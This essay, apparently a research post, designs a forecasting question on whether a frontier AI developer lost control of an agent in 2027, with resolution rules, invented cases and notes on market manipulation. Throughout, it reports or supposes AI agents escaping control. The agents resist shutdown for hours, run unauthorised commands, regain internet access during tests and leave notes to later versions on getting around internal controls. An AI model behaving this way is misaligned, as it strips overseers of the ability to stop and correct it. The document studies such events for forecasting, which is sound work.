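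A grace period, a stretch of extra time for evidence about events that fell inside the window, avoids this. Its length depends on how slowly news comes out. Suppose an escape is equally likely on any day of 2027 and takes six months on average to become public, with the same chance of coming out in each month that it is still secret. That average is longer than most of the lags known from 2026, because the slowest cases are still hidden. The share of escapes that would be public by the evidence deadline is then:

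- 57 percent with no grace period
- 74 percent with three months
- 84 percent with six months
- 94 percent with twelve months

Waiting twelve months instead of six doubles the delay but adds only 10 percentage points, compared with 27 from the first six months. Six months also gives an EU whistleblower who reports to an authority in December enough time to go to the press after the required wait. Someone studying AI incidents years later doesn't need a quick answer and could reasonably prefer twelve months.

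Forecasting should stop when the event window closes. After that, much of the remaining uncertainty is about whether particular people will speak, and those people could be forecasting too. Metaculus allows a question to close to forecasts well before it resolves.

### A sample question

This version combines official confirmation with a panel.

The forecasting question is "Will evidence available by 30 June 2028 show that a frontier developer lost control of an AI agent in 2027?" It covers agents run by or for Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI. A company lost control if an agent ran commands the company had not authorised, a person or an automatic control then tried to stop it by ending its process, revoking its access or shutting down a machine it was using, and it went on running unauthorised commands for at least 60 more minutes. An agent that nobody noticed, or that staff chose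 to leave running, does not count. Copies that the agent started count as the same agent, and if staff restart the agent, the 60 minutes begin again at their next attempt to stop it. Events during tests count unless the machines were simulated or the company had told the agent to resist a shutdown. The attempt to stop the agent must take place between 1 January and 31 December 2027, UTC, and forecasting closes at the end of that period. The question resolves yes if, by 30 June 2028, the company, a court, a government body or outside reviewers with access to the company's records state as fact that such an event happened. Allegations in a lawsuit or a news report are not enough, and neither is a lawsuit's account of what the company admitted. The question also resolves yes if a panel of three finds such an event more than 90 percent likely, on evidence it held by 30 June 2028. Each member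 writes down a probability, the median decides, and the panel publishes its answer and reasons by 31 July 2028. The question's author names the panel before forecasting opens, and members may not bet on the question or have financial ties to the five companies. They may read documents in confidence, and may rely on an unnamed insider if they have confirmed who the person is and what the person could see. Witnesses must tell the panel about any bets. A refusal to comment counts neither way. In all other cases the question resolves no, which means only that nobody met this standard in time.

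The fourth rule matters because the best-known escapes of 2026 happened during tests. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a US bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report a loss of control only if it happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". A forecasting question with that exclusion would have missed those escapes.

The tenth rule departs from common practice by not letting a question resolve as "Ambiguous". Metaculus can resolve a question this way when it is unclear what happened, and then scores nobody, as it did with *When will OpenAI unveil their secret AI project?* (2020). Insider accounts are nearly always contested at first, so a question that allowed this answer might never score anyone in the years when something had happened.

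### Four invented accounts

**A resigning researcher's general warning.** In May 2027 a researcher leaves one of the five companies and writes that the industry is going to lose control of its systems. The panel believes the researcher is sincere. But the warning mentions no agent, date or attempted shutdown, so the panel has no event to rate. The question stays open, and resolves no if nothing else comes out. The panel should still write to the researcher to ask what they saw.

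**An anonymous second-hand post.** Someone writes on a forum that a friend's team "couldn't kill" an agent for hours in June. The panel cannot identify the writer or the friend, so rule 8 prevents it from relying on the post, and the question also resolves no. An account like this raised the earlier probability of an escape only to about 14 percent. *What happened* relays a similar claim from an anonymous OpenAI insider, who said that related incidents had "been happening for a while", with agents allegedly leaving notes for later versions of themselves on how to get around internal controls. OpenAI has since described agents leaving messages for one another, so the insider may well have been right. But the claim gave no date and described no shutdown attempt, so it could not have settled this question.

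The engineer gives the panel an access log from October 2027. The panel authenticates it, and the owner of the outside machines confirms that it had no contract with the company. The company declines to comment. The panel is now 95 percent sure that the agent escaped. It puts the failed shutdown at 30 percent, because its only evidence is what colleagues told the engineer. Multiplying the two gives 29 percent, so the panel resolves the question as no.

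One more document would reverse the result. Suppose the engineer also has the incident ticket, which records a stop command at 23:52, and the log shows unauthorised commands until 07:30. If the panel becomes 97 percent sure of the failed shutdown, the combined probability is 92 percent and the question resolves yes. To pass 90 percent overall, the panel has to be about 95 percent sure of each part. The question would still resolve no if it required company confirmation or two first-hand witnesses.

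At the end of August 2028, eight months after the question closes, a former on-call engineer publishes a ticket from November 2027, and the company admits that its staff fought an agent for three hours. The event meets every rule except the evidence deadline, so the question, which has already resolved "no", is not changed.

That answer is a false no, but adding a second question is a better remedy than changing it. The second question would have the same event window and an evidence deadline in December 2029, so the late account would affect its resolution without reopening the original. Metaculus does re-resolve some questions, but its general policy covers answers that were wrong given the information available at the time, and this one wasn't. Forecasters who gave a low probability because they expected the company to keep its secret were right about the question as written.

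### Where two careful resolvers could still disagree

During the 2026 Super Bowl, the rapper Cardi B danced on stage and mouthed lyrics without a microphone. *It's Not on the House*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, reports that Polymarket counted this as a performance, while its rival Kalshi read its own rules more conservatively. An AI incident leaves more room for such disagreement than a halftime show does.

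The Hugging Face case would have divided resolvers. In early July 2026 OpenAI's staff cut off the agents' access, and agents got back onto the internet after the tests resumed. One resolver could call this a failed attempt to stop the agents. Another could say that staff were responding to an apparent intruder and later restarted the tests themselves. Rules 2 and 3 are meant to settle this by requiring that the action aim to stop the agent and by resetting the clock after a restart. Resolvers might still disagree, based on the messages staff sent, about whether staff meant to stop the agents on 4 July.

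In its lawsuit, California says OpenAI told the state about more than 80 losses of control. Resolvers could disagree about whether this is the company's own confirmation or California's allegation that the company confirmed them. Under Rule 6, it counts as an allegation until the underlying document is available.

Panel members may also start from different priors. In the earlier calculation, that difference alone left one person at 45 percent and another at 95 after hearing the same two witnesses, so they would vote differently despite agreeing about everything the witnesses said. The question writer can prevent this by having the panel agree on and publish a starting probability for each company before forecasting opens. The wording still can't prevent one member from reaching 88 percent and another 92 after reading the same file.

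Precise wording also excludes events that a reader might expect to count. In June 2026 the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked when a major government would restrict an AI system's initial release. The order did not count because both models had already been released.

### Betting, misreading and forecasters on the inside

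Betting money on the question gives people a reason to invent testimony. A person who buys 50,000 yes shares at 20 cents spends $10,000. If forged testimony pushes the price to 40 cents, those shares are worth $20,000. The forger can sell them before the question resolves, so even an excellent panel doesn't remove the temptation. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) reports on a related weakness in bets about asset prices, where traders can buy or sell the asset that decides the bet. The researchers contrast these with bets on elections and sport. A question about testimony is closer to the bitcoin case, because a single person can supply the evidence.

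The forger would also have help spreading the story. According to Axios' *Prediction markets have a fake news problem* (2026), the big prediction markets' social media accounts push false and misleading claims to millions of people. Someone holding "No" shares could instead offer a real witness money to wait until July 2028. The question is therefore better suited to a site that awards points than to one that pays cash, even though cash might attract more careful forecasters.

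A no resolution will mislead people however clearly the question's author explains it. In the example from the start, the event had a 40 percent probability, and acceptable evidence would come out in half of the cases where it happened. After a no, the probability that the event happened is still 25 percent (0.20 ÷ 0.80). Forecasts need the same correction. On Metaculus, 14 forecasters gave a 7 percent chance that someone would confirm before 2027 that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in had copied out OpenAI's model weights. If a real theft had a one in three chance of being confirmed by then, that forecast would imply a 21 percent chance that it happened.

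Specialists can also mistake the share of people expected to give an answer for a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of its panel would later say that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23 percent, and the institute's report presented that figure as a probability until critics objected, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

Insiders may be among the forecasters. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* found that in the twelve hours before political markets on Polymarket closed, people placed more longshot bets on the winning side than on the losing side. Inside knowledge could explain that pattern, but so could late public news. In 2023, some traders on Manifold suspected insider trading when two accounts, one of them the market creator's, kept buying yes on a market about a forthcoming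 statement on AI and extinction. Others feared that the creator planned to resolve the market falsely. One account's early bets were worth only about $3 each, but the two accounts then placed increasingly large orders, according to *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted*.

An engineer who quietly moves a prediction market from 10 to 60 percent gives the public some information, but nobody can question the engineer about what they saw. Some people would welcome this as a safer way to blow the whistle, though the engineer may be breaking a confidentiality agreement, and a company that hunts for leakers could try to trace the account. If the engineer later speaks to the panel, the panel should ignore the market price when it weighs the testimony, because using both would count the same evidence twice.
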